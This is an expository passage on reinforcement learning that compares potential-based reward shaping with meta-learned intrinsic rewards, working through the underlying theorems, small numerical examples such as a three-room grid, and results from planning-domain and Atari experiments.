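# Learned shaping potentials and meta-learned intrinsic rewards compared

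## The problem and the two approaches

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number it receives after each action. The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state s' when the agent takes action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a, s'), and a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

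A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by γ once for each earlier step, so later rewards count for less. The value of a state under a policy, V(s), is the expected return from that state onwards. Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. An optimal policy has the highest attainable value in every state, and V* and Q* are its values.

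An agent that plans only one step ahead can miss a larger delayed reward. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent starts in state S. The action "left" gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. The action "right" gives a reward of 0 and leads to state M, where the only action gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. Going right has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and going left has a return of 1, so the optimal policy goes right, with V*(S) = 9 and V*(M) = 10. The one-step agent goes left because it compares only the immediate rewards, 0 and 1.

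This planner is a bounded agent, one that cannot compute or learn the optimal policy because its planning depth, data, memory or training time is limited. Nearly all practical agents are bounded. One remedy is to make the agent plan deeper, and another is to give the same agent a different reward.

That second remedy depends on separating two jobs that a reward function normally does. It sets the standard by which people judge behaviour, which defines the task, and it trains the agent. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, called using one function for both jobs a confound and asked when separating them helps. The reward people use to judge behaviour is the designer's reward (papers also call it the extrinsic, objective or task reward), and its sum over the agent's behaviour is the designer's return. The reward used for training can be a different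 function. For the task above, a training reward is good if it sends the one-step planner right, whatever its values.

Researchers have learned such training rewards in two ways. One restricts the reward to a form that provably leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The other leaves the form unrestricted and adjusts the reward to increase the designer's return.

### Potential-based shaping

Shaping, the practice of adding rewards for progress, predates any theory of when it is safe. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give a simple example of how it fails. A bicycle moves along a row of states towards a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discount. If the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1. Going forward and back then earns 1 each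 time, so an agent that repeats this forever eventually collects more than the goal gives. Klassen also quotes a real example from Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards the goal without punishing it for driving away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

The cure is to charge for the way back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, used a potential for this: a function Φ that gives each state a number, meant to say how promising the state is. On a move from s to s' the agent receives, on top of the designer's reward,

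F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the bicycle's row, a step forward still earns the extra 3, but a step back loses it, so the round trip has a total reward of −2, as it did without the shaping reward. The theorem generalizes this result. For any potential, a policy is optimal under R + F if and only if it is optimal under R, a property called policy invariance.

The proof is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Take a run through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, and let U be its return under the designer's reward. The return with shaping is

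U + Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)], summed from t = 0 to N − 1.

The potential of each intermediate state occurs twice. State s₁ contributes γΦ(s₁) when the agent enters it and −γΦ(s₁) when the agent leaves it, and the same goes for s₂ up to s_{N−1}. Only the two ends survive:

shaped return = U + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

In a task that never ends, with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) goes to zero as N grows. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), which the agent's actions cannot change because it depends only on the starting state. Averaging over runs gives every policy a shaped value of V(s) − Φ(s) and a shaped Q-value of Q(s, a) − Φ(s). All actions available in a state lose the same amount, so their ranking does not change. As Klassen points out, the differences in value between policies do not change either, so shaping preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones.

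Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can help a bounded agent because such an agent does not follow the best policy, and shaping can greatly change the policy it does follow. Because the intermediate potentials cancel in the sum, a planner that looks d steps ahead under the shaped reward maximises the designer's reward over those d steps plus γᵈΦ(s_d), less a constant. The potential therefore serves as an estimate of the return beyond the planner's horizon.

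With Φ(S) = 9, Φ(M) = 10 and Φ(end) = 0 in the two-state task, going right gives a shaped reward of 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 and going left gives 1 + 0 − 9 = −8, so the one-step planner goes right. At M it receives 10 + 0 − 10 = 0, so the total return from going right is 0, which is the original return of 9 minus Φ(S).

These potentials are the optimal values of the two states, which is why the numbers come out cleanly. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) showed in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* that with Φ = V*, the expected shaped reward of an action is Q*(s, a) − V*(s). This is zero for an optimal action and negative for every other, so the agent can tell a mistake from the next reward. Knowing V* would leave little to learn, but a rough potential can be enough. Here any Φ(M) above 10/9 makes the planner go right, while a lower one leaves it going left. The policy invariance theorem holds in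 both cases, so it does not guarantee that a potential will help.

Ng and colleagues designed their potentials by hand. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a square grid to a goal in the opposite corner, with a reward of −1 per step. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Progress towards the goal should therefore be about 0.8 cells per step, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They also tried half that potential. In another grid, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and they based the potential on an estimate of the steps remaining, given the number of flags already collected. They reported substantial reductions in learning time. Designing both potentials required someone who knew the task's layout and could guess at its value function. Learning the potential replaces this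 manual work.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward cannot be written as a difference of potentials, then for some transition probabilities and some designer's reward, training on the sum gives a suboptimal policy. So no other form of addition is safe for all transition dynamics, though other additions may still be harmless in some tasks. Ng and colleagues also allow for exceptions when one assumes more about the decision process.

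When the dynamics are known and fixed, many more changes to the reward are safe. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) set out to find all the reward changes that preserve optimal policies in a given task. For example, a designer can shift reward from one possible next state to another if the action's expected reward stays the same, or assign any reward to a transition that cannot occur. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant is safe in any task. Shaping with a potential is safe even when the dynamics are unknown, which matters most to a designer who has no model of the environment.

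The proof requires the end term γᴺΦ(s_N) to vanish, a condition that implementations can miss. The term vanishes when a task goes on forever, but most experiments use episodes that end, so it stays in the sum and depends on the agent's final state. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gave a counterexample with two terminal states. Entering the good one gives a reward of 100 and entering the bad one gives 0, but the good one has a potential of 10 and the bad one a potential of 1000. The shaped rewards for entering them are 100 + 10γ and 1000γ, so for any γ above 10/99 the agent learns to prefer the bad one.

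With discounting, even a single terminal state can change the optimal policy if its potential is nonzero, because the agent can choose when to reach it. Suppose the end of the two-state task has a potential of 100 instead of 0. Leaving out the constant Φ(S), going left is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 100 = 91 and going right is worth 9 + 0.81 × 100 = 90, so the optimal policy changes from going right to going left.

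Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero at whatever state a run stops in, even if a time limit cuts the run off. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in runs that pass through it. He had earlier proposed dropping the shaping reward on the final step, but found that this does not work because the misleading difference can occur one step earlier. Setting the final potential to zero cancels, at the end of the run, all the shaping reward the agent has accumulated. Ng and colleagues had left the shaping reward undefined for moves out of a goal state, which is reasonable because there are none, but the goal's potential still enters the reward for moving into it.

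Even adding a constant to every reward can cause this problem. In an endless task, a constant c per step is a difference of potentials, with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) everywhere, so it doesn't change which policy is best. In a task that ends, the potential must drop to zero at the end, which requires a correction that a bare constant lacks. If 10 is subtracted from the reward at each step of the two-state task, the total reward is −9 for going left and −10 for going right, so the agent does best by ending the task early.

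The theorem also assumes a fixed potential, as Bahrpeyma (2026) stresses in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, so a potential that changes during training needs a further argument.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Many agents learn by keeping a table of Q-values and updating one entry after each step. In Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, the agent moves its estimate for (s, a) a fraction of the way towards r + γ max Q(s', a'), where r is the reward just received. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two such learners. One starts from a table Q₀ and receives the designer's reward plus shaping rewards based on a potential Φ, while the other starts from Q₀ + Φ and receives only the designer's reward.

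Given the same sequence of experiences, the two learners make identical corrections throughout. The proof is by induction. Suppose their corrections have agreed so far. The shaped learner's next error includes γΦ(s') − Φ(s) because its reward does. The other learner's error includes the same two terms because its Q-values for s' and s started with Φ(s') and Φ(s) added. The next corrections therefore agree too. The two Q-tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so any rule that chooses actions by the differences between Q-values makes the same choices from either table. Greedy choice is such a rule, as are the two usual ways of adding random exploration to it.

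For a learner that stores its values in a table, potential-based shaping is equivalent to choosing the starting values, so Wiewiora advised setting them directly instead of shaping. The result extends to related methods such as Sarsa, but it requires discrete states. He left open the case of continuous states, where a neural network or another approximation replaces the table and Φ can't simply be written into it.

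The equivalence also explains how a potential can slow learning without changing the optimal policy. If the starting values are too low, the time needed to find a goal for the first time can grow exponentially with the size of the task, so learning may take impractically long. Optimistic starting values keep this time polynomial, at least in deterministic environments. Experience gradually overwrites starting values, so a tabular agent that keeps exploring and learning will eventually correct a bad potential. It won't correct for an arbitrary bonus, because it receives the bonus again at every visit and learns values that include it.

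### The optimal reward problem

The other approach begins by asking which training reward would be best for a particular agent, and leaves open what such a reward should look like. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, posed the question with evolution in mind. Animals have rewards built into them, for food but also for play and exploration, and natural selection judges the result by reproductive success. Selection corresponds to the designer and fitness to the designer's return. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the definition as a formula:

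r* = arg max over r in 𝓡 of 𝔼[F(h)], where e ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), e⟩.

A is the agent with all its limitations, 𝓡 is the set of reward functions it could use, and P is a distribution over environments. The agent spends its lifetime in an environment e sampled from P, learning from the reward r, and h is the full history of that lifetime. F(h) is the fitness of that history, which here is the designer's return. Finding r* is called the optimal reward problem, after Sorg's (2011) dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem*.

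Meta-learning an intrinsic reward involves two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent learns a policy from its current reward. The outer loop changes that reward based on the agent's return, as measured by the designer's reward. Here, "intrinsic reward" means a reward function of any form whose parameters are learned in such an outer loop, and which is used to train the agent but not to evaluate it.

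The set 𝓡 contains the designer's own reward, so by definition the best member of 𝓡 does at least as well as the designer's reward on average over the environments. However, a real search may miss the best member, and this does not establish when that member is strictly better. Sorg and colleagues argued that an agent that can already maximise the designer's return should have nothing to gain from a different reward, and they conjectured that a bounded agent would often gain.

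This is because the formula scores the agent's actual behaviour, not the policy that would be optimal under r. If the one-step planner is given a bonus of 2 for going right instead of a potential, it compares 2 with 1 and goes right. The bonus is not a difference of potentials, because a potential that added 2 on the way into M would subtract an equivalent amount on the way out. The bonus happens to be harmless in this task, because the full return with it is 11 for going right, against 1 for the alternative.

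But the reward does not have to be harmless in that sense to work. If the bonus stays and the training reward at M is −10 instead of 10, the optimal policy under this reward goes left, since 2 − 0.9 × 10 = −7 is less than 1. The one-step planner does not take the −10 into account when it chooses, so it still goes right and collects a designer's return of 9. By the formula, this reward is exactly as good as the one with 10 at M. But a planner that looks two steps ahead would go left under it and collect 1, whereas it would collect 9 under the designer's own reward. An optimal reward is fitted to a particular agent's limitations, so it can help that agent but harm a more capable one.

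The experiment in the 2009 paper follows the same logic in a less contrived setting. An agent on a 6 × 6 grid gained fitness by eating but not by drinking, and it could not eat while thirsty. Food and water were in different corners. The agent learned by Q-learning over a lifetime of 75,000 steps, and Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions that depended on hunger and thirst. The best of these penalised thirst, as did every other one that outperformed the best reward function based only on fitness. With enough time, the agent could in principle have learned the value of drinking from a reward for food alone, but the thirst penalty let it learn this sooner.

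Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Rewards that made not being thirsty too attractive led the agent to drink enough but eat too little. This is an early and mild case of drift, in which a learned reward comes to favour behaviour that earns a lower designer's return than the agent could otherwise obtain.

In the 2010 paper, Singh and colleagues put food in boxes that the agent had to open. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps, so nothing it did in that time could raise its fitness. The best of 54,000 rewards penalized the agent less for being hungry when a box was half open than for being hungry otherwise. The agent spent the empty period opening boxes and learning the way between them, so it was ready when food appeared. Some rewards made the agent open boxes even more often, but it then did not take the time to eat.

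Part of the advantage in these experiments came from using rewards that were slightly negative in most states. These did far better than rewards that were zero there, presumably because they made the initial Q-values look optimistic and so drove exploration. By Wiewiora's result, a potential could do the same. But optimism doesn't explain the whole advantage, because the best rewards beat the best fitness-based ones even when the latter could use the same negative values. The experimenters searched exhaustively over a few numbers attached to features they had picked, which shows that better rewards exist but not how to find one in a large space. Sorg and colleagues found similar gains for planners with too little depth. Later work replaces the exhaustive search with a meta-gradient, which is the gradient of the designer's return with respect to the reward's parameters, taken through the agent's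 policy update.

The two approaches differ in what form the reward can take and what signal they learn it from. A learned potential assigns one number to each state, and the shaping reward can only be a difference between these numbers. The potential is usually learned from an estimate of value. Zou and colleagues, for instance, train theirs towards V*, so it is judged by how well it predicts returns. An intrinsic reward can attach any number to any event, and is judged by how much of the designer's reward an agent collects after training on it.

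The form of the added reward and the signal used to train it are separate choices, though they usually come in pairs. A designer can keep the potential form and tune Φ using the designer's return. An experiment that compares a value-based potential with an unconstrained intrinsic reward changes both the form and the signal, so if one performs better, we can't tell from the result alone which change was responsible.

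## Potentials computed from a simplified model of the task

When the optimal values are unknown, a designer can solve an easier version of the task, called the abstract model, and use its values as the potential. The abstract model can merge many states into one or drop some of the task's constraints.

Merging states takes four steps:

1. The designer chooses a function f that maps each state s to an abstract state z = f(s), for example each position in a building to the room around it.
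2. The designer, or a learning program, works out which abstract states lead to which others and what reward R̄(z, z') each move earns.
3. A planner solves this model. If its moves are deterministic, the planner can start with V̄(z) = 0 everywhere and repeat V̄(z) ← max over z' of [R̄(z, z') + γ̄V̄(z')] until the values stop changing. Here γ̄ is the abstract model's own discount factor.
4. Every state takes on the value of its group: Φ(s) = V̄(f(s)).

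The agent then trains on the full task with the shaping reward from Φ. The potential no longer changes, so policy invariance holds as long as Φ is zero wherever an episode stops.

Marthi (2007), in *Automatic Shaping and Decomposition of Reward Functions*, automated much of this. The designer supplies the groups of states and a set of options (multi-step actions such as "go to the next room"). The program learns what each option does, solves the resulting model and uses the model's values to shape the reward. Marthi also studied agents whose units work on different tasks at once and each need their own share of the reward. Finding a good division often required shaping the reward first. Learning was significantly faster in both settings.

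*Uniform State Abstraction For Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a trade-off in the size of the groups. A coarse model is easy to solve but gives the agent less guidance, while the more useful values of a fine model can require too much computation.

### A grid of rooms

Suppose, for example, that three rooms of ten by ten cells, A, B and C, lie in a row, with a door between A and B and another between B and C. The agent starts in A, moves one cell at a time and receives a reward of 100 when it reaches the goal, a single cell in C. Its discount factor is 0.99.

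The abstract model has four states: the three rooms and the goal. Crossing a room takes roughly ten steps, and 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.9, so we use 0.9 as the abstract discount factor. Working backwards from the goal gives V̄(C) = 100, V̄(B) = 0.9 × 100 = 90 and V̄(A) = 0.9 × 90 = 81. The goal ends the task, so its value is 0. The shaping rewards are calculated from these four values.

| Move | Calculation | Shaping reward |
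|---|---|---|
| One step inside A | 0.99 × 81 − 81 | −0.81 |
| Through the door from A to B | 0.99 × 90 − 81 | 8.10 |
| Back from B to A | 0.99 × 81 − 90 | −9.81 |
| One step inside B | 0.99 × 90 − 90 | −0.90 |
| Through the door from B to C | 0.99 × 100 − 90 | 9.00 |
| From C onto the goal | 0.99 × 0 − 100 | −100 (plus the designer's 100) |

Every step inside a room gets the same shaping reward, whichever way the agent moves, so the agent has to find each door by trial and error. But it gets a signal as soon as it goes through a door, whereas without shaping it gets none until it has crossed all three rooms.

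### Plans and abstract values in a flag maze

A potential that covers every route to the goal can work worse than one that covers a single route. *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ and Kudenko, 2008) reports this result for a maze of 13 × 18 cells with five rooms and two halls. The agent had to collect six flags and take them to a goal cell. Reaching that cell ended the episode and gave a reward proportional to the number of flags collected, so an agent could easily learn to take a short route that collected few flags. Each abstract state recorded which room or hall the agent was in and which flags it held, which makes 7 × 2⁶ = 448 abstract states.

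Grześ and Kudenko solved this abstract model and used its values as one potential. For another, they described the same map in STRIPS, a notation that lists what must be true before each action and what the action makes true or false. A standard planner then found a 16-step route through all the flags. The potential of a state on this route was its step number. A state off the route took the potential of the last state on the route that the agent had visited, so that the agent could leave the route without a penalty.

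They trained agents with Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates towards the value of the action the agent actually takes next. In ten runs without shaping, the agent never learned to collect more than one flag. With the plan-based potential, it learned to collect all six, though not in every run. The abstract model's potential did worse than the plan-based one and worse than less informed methods, including a potential that just counted flags.

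Grześ and Kudenko's explanation is that abstract values rise towards the goal along many routes, while the plan's potential rises along only one. In one run, the agent entered 202 different abstract states with the abstract model's potential and 106 with the plan's. With the abstract model's potential, it spread its experience over many long routes and had learned none of them well by the time the short route, in which it takes a single flag straight to the goal, began to look best. However, Grześ and Kudenko had scaled the abstract values so that neighbouring states differed by one, to match the plan's step numbers. The scaled potential therefore ranked the states without estimating their returns, and unscaled values might have done better.

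DynaQ, a stronger learner that also learns a model of the maze and makes extra updates from simulated steps, needed less help from shaping. It collected 5.4 of the six flags on average without shaping, and all six in all ten runs with the plan-based potential.

### When the map is wrong

Suppose the building in the example has a fourth room, D, whose only door leads to A, but the map wrongly shows another door from D to C. The abstract model then gives D a value of 90, the same as B. The agent receives 8.10 for entering D, finds no door to C, and loses 9.81 when it leaves.

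The optimal policy does not change, but learning takes longer. Wiewiora's equivalence between potentials and starting values gives a rough estimate of the delay. A Q-learner in effect starts with a value of 90 for every action in D and 81 for every action in A, so stepping out of D looks worth 0.99 × 81 = 80.2. With a learning rate of 1, each update inside D lowers a value by about 1%, so each value needs about a dozen updates before leaving looks better than staying. Room D has 100 cells with four actions each, so an agent that always takes the highest-valued action would spend nearly 5,000 steps there. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would need about ten times as many. Random exploration may take the agent out sooner, but it will tend to return to D until the values have fallen.

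Grześ and Kudenko tested such a case by giving the planner a connection between two rooms, E and B, that the maze did not have. They called the effect "destructive for SARSA", even though their potential did not punish the agent for leaving the plan. DynaQ still found a near-optimal solution, and did better with the faulty plan than with no shaping or with the flag count. Its simulated steps can correct a misleading value without the agent walking the route again.

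The opposite mistake, where the maze had a door between E and B that the planner did not know about, did little harm. The agent found the door and earned a larger shaping reward for using it, because the potential jumped from 6 to 9. Other errors were harder to overcome. When the planner did not know about one of the flags, only DynaQ with plan-based shaping did better than the faulty plan. When the plan collected the flags in an inefficient order, only DynaQ with the sum of the plan-based potential and the flag count did better than the plan.

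### Several levels and a second learner

A single abstract model may still be too hard to solve, or too coarse to help. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) uses a series of them. For a robot, the full task might use exact coordinates and orientation, the next model a grid of cells, and the coarsest a map of rooms. Training starts with the coarsest model, and the values learned at each level become the potential for the next, more detailed level. The designer has to specify which states correspond between levels but not which actions do, and so doesn't have to translate "leave the room" into motor commands. A simulator with its noise switched off can also serve as an abstract model.

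Cipollone and colleagues deliberately keep the potential of an episode's final state instead of setting it to zero, as Grześ's remedy would. Suppose a time limit ends each episode in the three-room example after 50 steps. With a final potential of zero, every run that misses the goal has a shaped return of −81, wherever it ends. If the final state keeps its potential, a run that ends in C has a return of 0.99⁵⁰ × 100 − 81 = −20.5 and one that ends in A has −32.0. The agent then gets a higher return for ending closer to the goal, but the optimal policy under this reward may no longer be optimal for the task.

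To recover the optimal policy, Cipollone and colleagues run two learners on the same experience. The first trains on the shaped reward and chooses the actions. The second trains only on the designer's reward, and they keep its policy. This requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn the best policy from actions that another policy chose. They proved that the second learner converges to the optimal policy, provided that the first keeps trying every action.

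Any reward could guide the first learner, including an unrestricted intrinsic reward that is not a difference of potentials, because it affects only which experience the second learner gets. But convergence in the limit does not limit how many steps learning takes, and a misleading reward can still send the agent to the wrong places for a long time. Cipollone and colleagues therefore define an exploration loss, which measures how far the best policy under the shaped reward is from an optimal policy for the task. In their experiments, errors in the abstract models reduced performance only to a limited extent.

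### Planning heuristics as potentials

When a task has a symbolic description, a program can derive the simplified model without a designer's help. A classical planning problem consists of the facts true at the start, the facts that must be true at the end, and a set of STRIPS actions with deterministic effects. Planners often estimate the distance to the goal by assuming that actions never make a fact false. In this relaxed problem, a robot that has moved from one room to another counts as being in both, so it never has to go back.

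In *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning*, Gehring, Asai and colleagues (2021) turned two such estimates, or heuristics, into potentials. The heuristic h-add computes the cost of reaching each goal fact separately and adds these costs, so it can count a shared step several times. The heuristic h-FF builds a plan for the relaxed problem and counts each action in it once.

Their agent received −1 per step until it reached the goal. The obvious potential is −h(s), but a heuristic counts all steps equally while the agent's return discounts later ones. With ten steps to go and γ = 0.9, the optimal value is −6.5 and not −10. Gehring and colleagues therefore discounted the heuristic too:

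Φ(s) = −(1 − γ^h(s)) / (1 − γ).

With a perfect heuristic, this potential equals the optimal value. It also avoids numerical errors at dead ends, where h is infinite, because it cannot fall below −1/(1 − γ). In the experiments γ was 0.999999, so discounting barely changed ordinary distances, and the lower bound at dead ends mattered more.

The agent's neural network learned only the difference between the task's value and Φ. Gehring and colleagues trained it on small problems from eight domains of the International Planning Competition, with 20 runs for each setting. They then added Φ back and used the sum to guide greedy best-first search, which always continues from the state that looks closest to the goal. The test problems were much larger. In the blocks domain, for instance, agents trained with 2 to 6 objects and were tested with 10 to 50. A problem counted as solved if the search found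 a plan within 100,000 state evaluations. The table gives the number solved in five of the domains, averaged over the runs for the trained agents.

| Domain (test problems) | h-add, no training | h-FF, no training | Trained without shaping | Trained with h-add | Trained with h-FF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks (250) | 126 | 87 | 73.1 | 186.6 | 104 |
| Ferry (250) | 138 | 250 | 40.4 | 233.9 | 250 |
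| Gripper (250) | 250 | 250 | 47.5 | 250 | 250 |
| Logistics (250) | 106 | 243 | 0 | 54.1 | 79.8 |
| Miconic (442) | 442 | 442 | 143.3 | 442 | 440.8 |

The agents trained with shaping solved far more problems than those trained without it, but the difference overstates how much shaping helped them learn. A shaped agent still uses its heuristic during the test, as part of the value that guides the search, while an unshaped agent has only what it learned. In the gripper domain, either heuristic solves every problem without training.

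Comparing each shaped agent with its own heuristic is fairer. On that comparison, training improved results with both heuristics in blocks and with h-add in ferry, but worsened them with both in logistics. It also worsened results in satellite, where h-FF solved 222 of 250 problems before training and 163.2 after. In parking, the number of problems solved with h-add rose from 607 to 619 of 700, a gain smaller than the standard error.

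The number of times the agents reached a goal during training is better evidence for faster learning. In logistics, it rose from 93 without shaping to 502 with h-add and 488 with h-FF. In blocks, it rose from 362 to 527 with h-add and 621 with h-FF. The exception was h-add in visitall, where the agents reached a goal 198 times, compared with 211 without shaping. So in logistics, the potential helped agents reach goals in small problems, but what they learned there made the heuristic worse on large ones.

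Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning*, found a much smaller benefit. They compared nine training signals on nine domains from the 2023 competition, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that updates the policy in small gradient steps. Agents rewarded only for the number of subgoals satisfied at the end of a run solved 40.4% of the problems, and adding a heuristic potential raised this to 41.6%. These are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.6 points. The potential raised the share solved in blocks (from 62.9% to 70.2%) and rovers (from 56.4% to 60.7%) but lowered it in ferry (from 7.4% to 5.5%).

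Part of the reason may be that these agents chose their actions using only the trained policy, without the heuristic. PPO also limits how much a potential can help. It makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which shaping doesn't change if the value estimates are accurate, so a potential can help only while they are inaccurate.

The potential also often led to much longer solutions, as in rovers. This is consistent with policy invariance because, without discounting, a long solution receives the same plain reward as a short one with the same outcome, and potential-based shaping keeps the two equal.

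## Potentials learned from value estimates

An agent can also take the potential from value estimates instead of a simplified model. The natural target for these estimates is V*. Zou and colleagues argue that V* is the best potential for credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier action caused a later reward, because each mistake then shows up in the next expected reward.

The agent does not know V* in advance, because V* is part of the solution it is looking for. Researchers have instead tried using the agent's current, imperfect estimate as the potential while it is still learning the task, or using an estimate from other tasks.

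### Estimates from the same task

*Online learning of shaping rewards in reinforcement learning* (Grześ and Kudenko, 2010) shows how an agent can learn a potential in parallel with its policy when nobody has the knowledge to write the potential by hand. Their related paper *Multigrid Reinforcement Learning with Reward Shaping* applies to agents that divide the state space into discrete cells, and *Learning Shaping Rewards in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* applies to agents that also learn how the environment works.

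The multigrid approach learns values on a coarse grid and uses them as the potential for a learner on a fine grid. Values spread faster on the coarse grid than on the fine one. Suppose the agent in the three-room example keeps one value per room, with a learning rate of 1 and the same discount of 0.9 per room. When it first reaches the goal, the value of C becomes 100. On the second run, the move from B to C raises B to 90, and on the third, the move from A to B raises A to 81. After three runs the agent has the same potential that the abstract model gave. Ordinary Q-learning moves value back only one cell per run, so on a path of 25 steps the goal's reward would take 25 runs to affect the first step.

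The agent has to find the goal once without help, because all the coarse values are zero until then. A potential computed from a map, by contrast, guides the agent from the first step.

Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, do without the second grid. Their potential is a multiple of the agent's current estimate of the state's value:

Φ(s) = η max Q(s, a), where the maximum is over actions.

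The number η sets the strength of the shaping, and the potential changes whenever Q does. Writing V(s) for max Q(s, a), the target for each update becomes

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γV(s') = r − ηV(s) + γ(1 + η)V(s').

Adamczyk and colleagues proved that repeated updates of this kind converge if η is small enough. If the entries of two Q-tables differ by at most d, then after one update of every entry they differ by at most (|η| + γ|1 + η|)d. The factor multiplying d is below 1 when η is between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). Each round of updates then brings the tables closer together, so all starting tables lead to the same limit.

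At the limit, the value of each state is V*(s)/(1 + η) and the potential is η/(1 + η) times V*(s). (The theorem as printed leaves out the η in the numerator, but its proof has it.) The Q-values become

Q*(s, a) − [η/(1 + η)] V*(s).

The subtracted term is the same for every action in a state, so the best action stays the best.

This proof covers only very weak shaping. At the upper end of the range, η/(1 + η) equals (1 − γ)/2, so the final potential is at most 5% of V* when γ is 0.9 and 0.5% when γ is 0.99. In the two-state task from the first section, the potential of M would stay below 0.5, but the one-step planner goes right only if that potential exceeds 10/9.

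Adamczyk and colleagues found that stronger shaping worked better. They first applied the exact updates to a 7 × 7 grid with γ = 0.8, where the proved limit on η is 0.11. The best η was about three times that limit and reduced the number of updates needed to converge by roughly 20%.

Adamczyk and colleagues then tried the method on 40 Atari video games with a deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the Q-table with a neural network. Each run lasted 10 million steps, with five runs per setting and six non-zero values of η between 0.5 and 10. With the best η for each game, shaping improved the score by more than 10% in 21 games and more than doubled it in five, but lowered it in six. The median score rose from 45% to 60% on a scale where a human player scores 100%. The counts for individual games somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose the best of six settings after seeing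 the results.

Across all the games, an η of about 2 worked best. With γ = 0.99, the theorem's limit on η is 0.005, so even the smallest value tested was about a hundred times too large. In the two-state task, the only action at M gives 10 and ends the task, so with η = 2 and a learning rate of 1, each update replaces Q(M) with 10 − 2Q(M). Starting from zero, Q(M) diverges, going to 10, −10, 30, −50 and so on. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update adds only 0.1 × (10 − 3Q(M)), and Q(M) settles at 10/3. Deep learning also uses small steps, which may be why large values of η did not make the Atari agents diverge.

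It is less obvious why the method should help, since the potential contains only information already in the Q-values. Adamczyk and colleagues partly explain this by showing that, for a learner that estimates only state values, the shaping is equivalent to dividing the reward by 1 + η and multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η. For a learner that estimates Q-values, the shaping also changes how large state values are relative to the differences between actions. With η = 2, for example, state values shrink to a third, but the differences between actions in a state stay the same size, which may make it easier for a network to tell the actions apart. All the Atari runs used the same learning rate, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain a better-tuned DQN would have achieved without shaping.

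The method also improved learning on a pendulum task with continuous actions, where the agent was less sensitive to the choice of η. A negative η did worse than no shaping in every experiment with neural networks, although the theorem allows it.

### Estimates from other tasks

An agent that faces many similar tasks can learn a potential on some of them and use it on the rest. Konidaris and Barto's *Autonomous Shaping* (2006) is an early example of transferring learned shaping between tasks. Zou and colleagues group it with other early work whose limitations included hand-chosen features, models too simple for complex environments and no way to adapt the shaping to a new task.

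Zou and colleagues use meta-learning, which means learning from many tasks something that speeds up learning on new ones. Their tasks share a set of states but can differ in their actions, dynamics and rewards. A single neural network has two outputs, a value V(s) and an advantage A(s, a) for each action, and combines them as

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − max A(s, a').

Subtracting the maximum makes V(s) equal to the highest Q-value in the state, so V approaches V* as Q approaches Q*. In each round, the program samples several tasks, collects experience in them and takes one Q-learning step per task, producing a slightly different copy of the network for each. It then updates the shared network to bring its Q-values closer to those of the copies, and uses the shared network's V as the potential.

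This procedure has an inner and an outer loop, like the methods that learn an intrinsic reward, but its outer loop reduces an error between value estimates instead of increasing the designer's return. It produces a potential, so the meta-learned reward is still restricted in form. Shaping a new task's reward with the fixed potential leaves that task's optimal policies unchanged, however badly the meta-training went.

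A single potential for many tasks has to compromise between them. The ideal objective is to minimise the average squared difference between Φ(s) and each task's V*(s), which is achieved by setting Φ(s) to the mean of V*(s) over the tasks. The compromise matters only if the state doesn't reveal which task the agent is in, and the two experiments differ in whether it does.

In the first experiment, the agent pushed a cart to keep a pole upright. The pole's length varied between 0.25 and 5 across tasks, and the four-number state did not include it. The agent received a reward of 1 per step for up to 200 steps, whether the pole was steady or about to fall. Zou and colleagues meta-trained for 500 rounds of ten tasks each and tested on 40 new poles.

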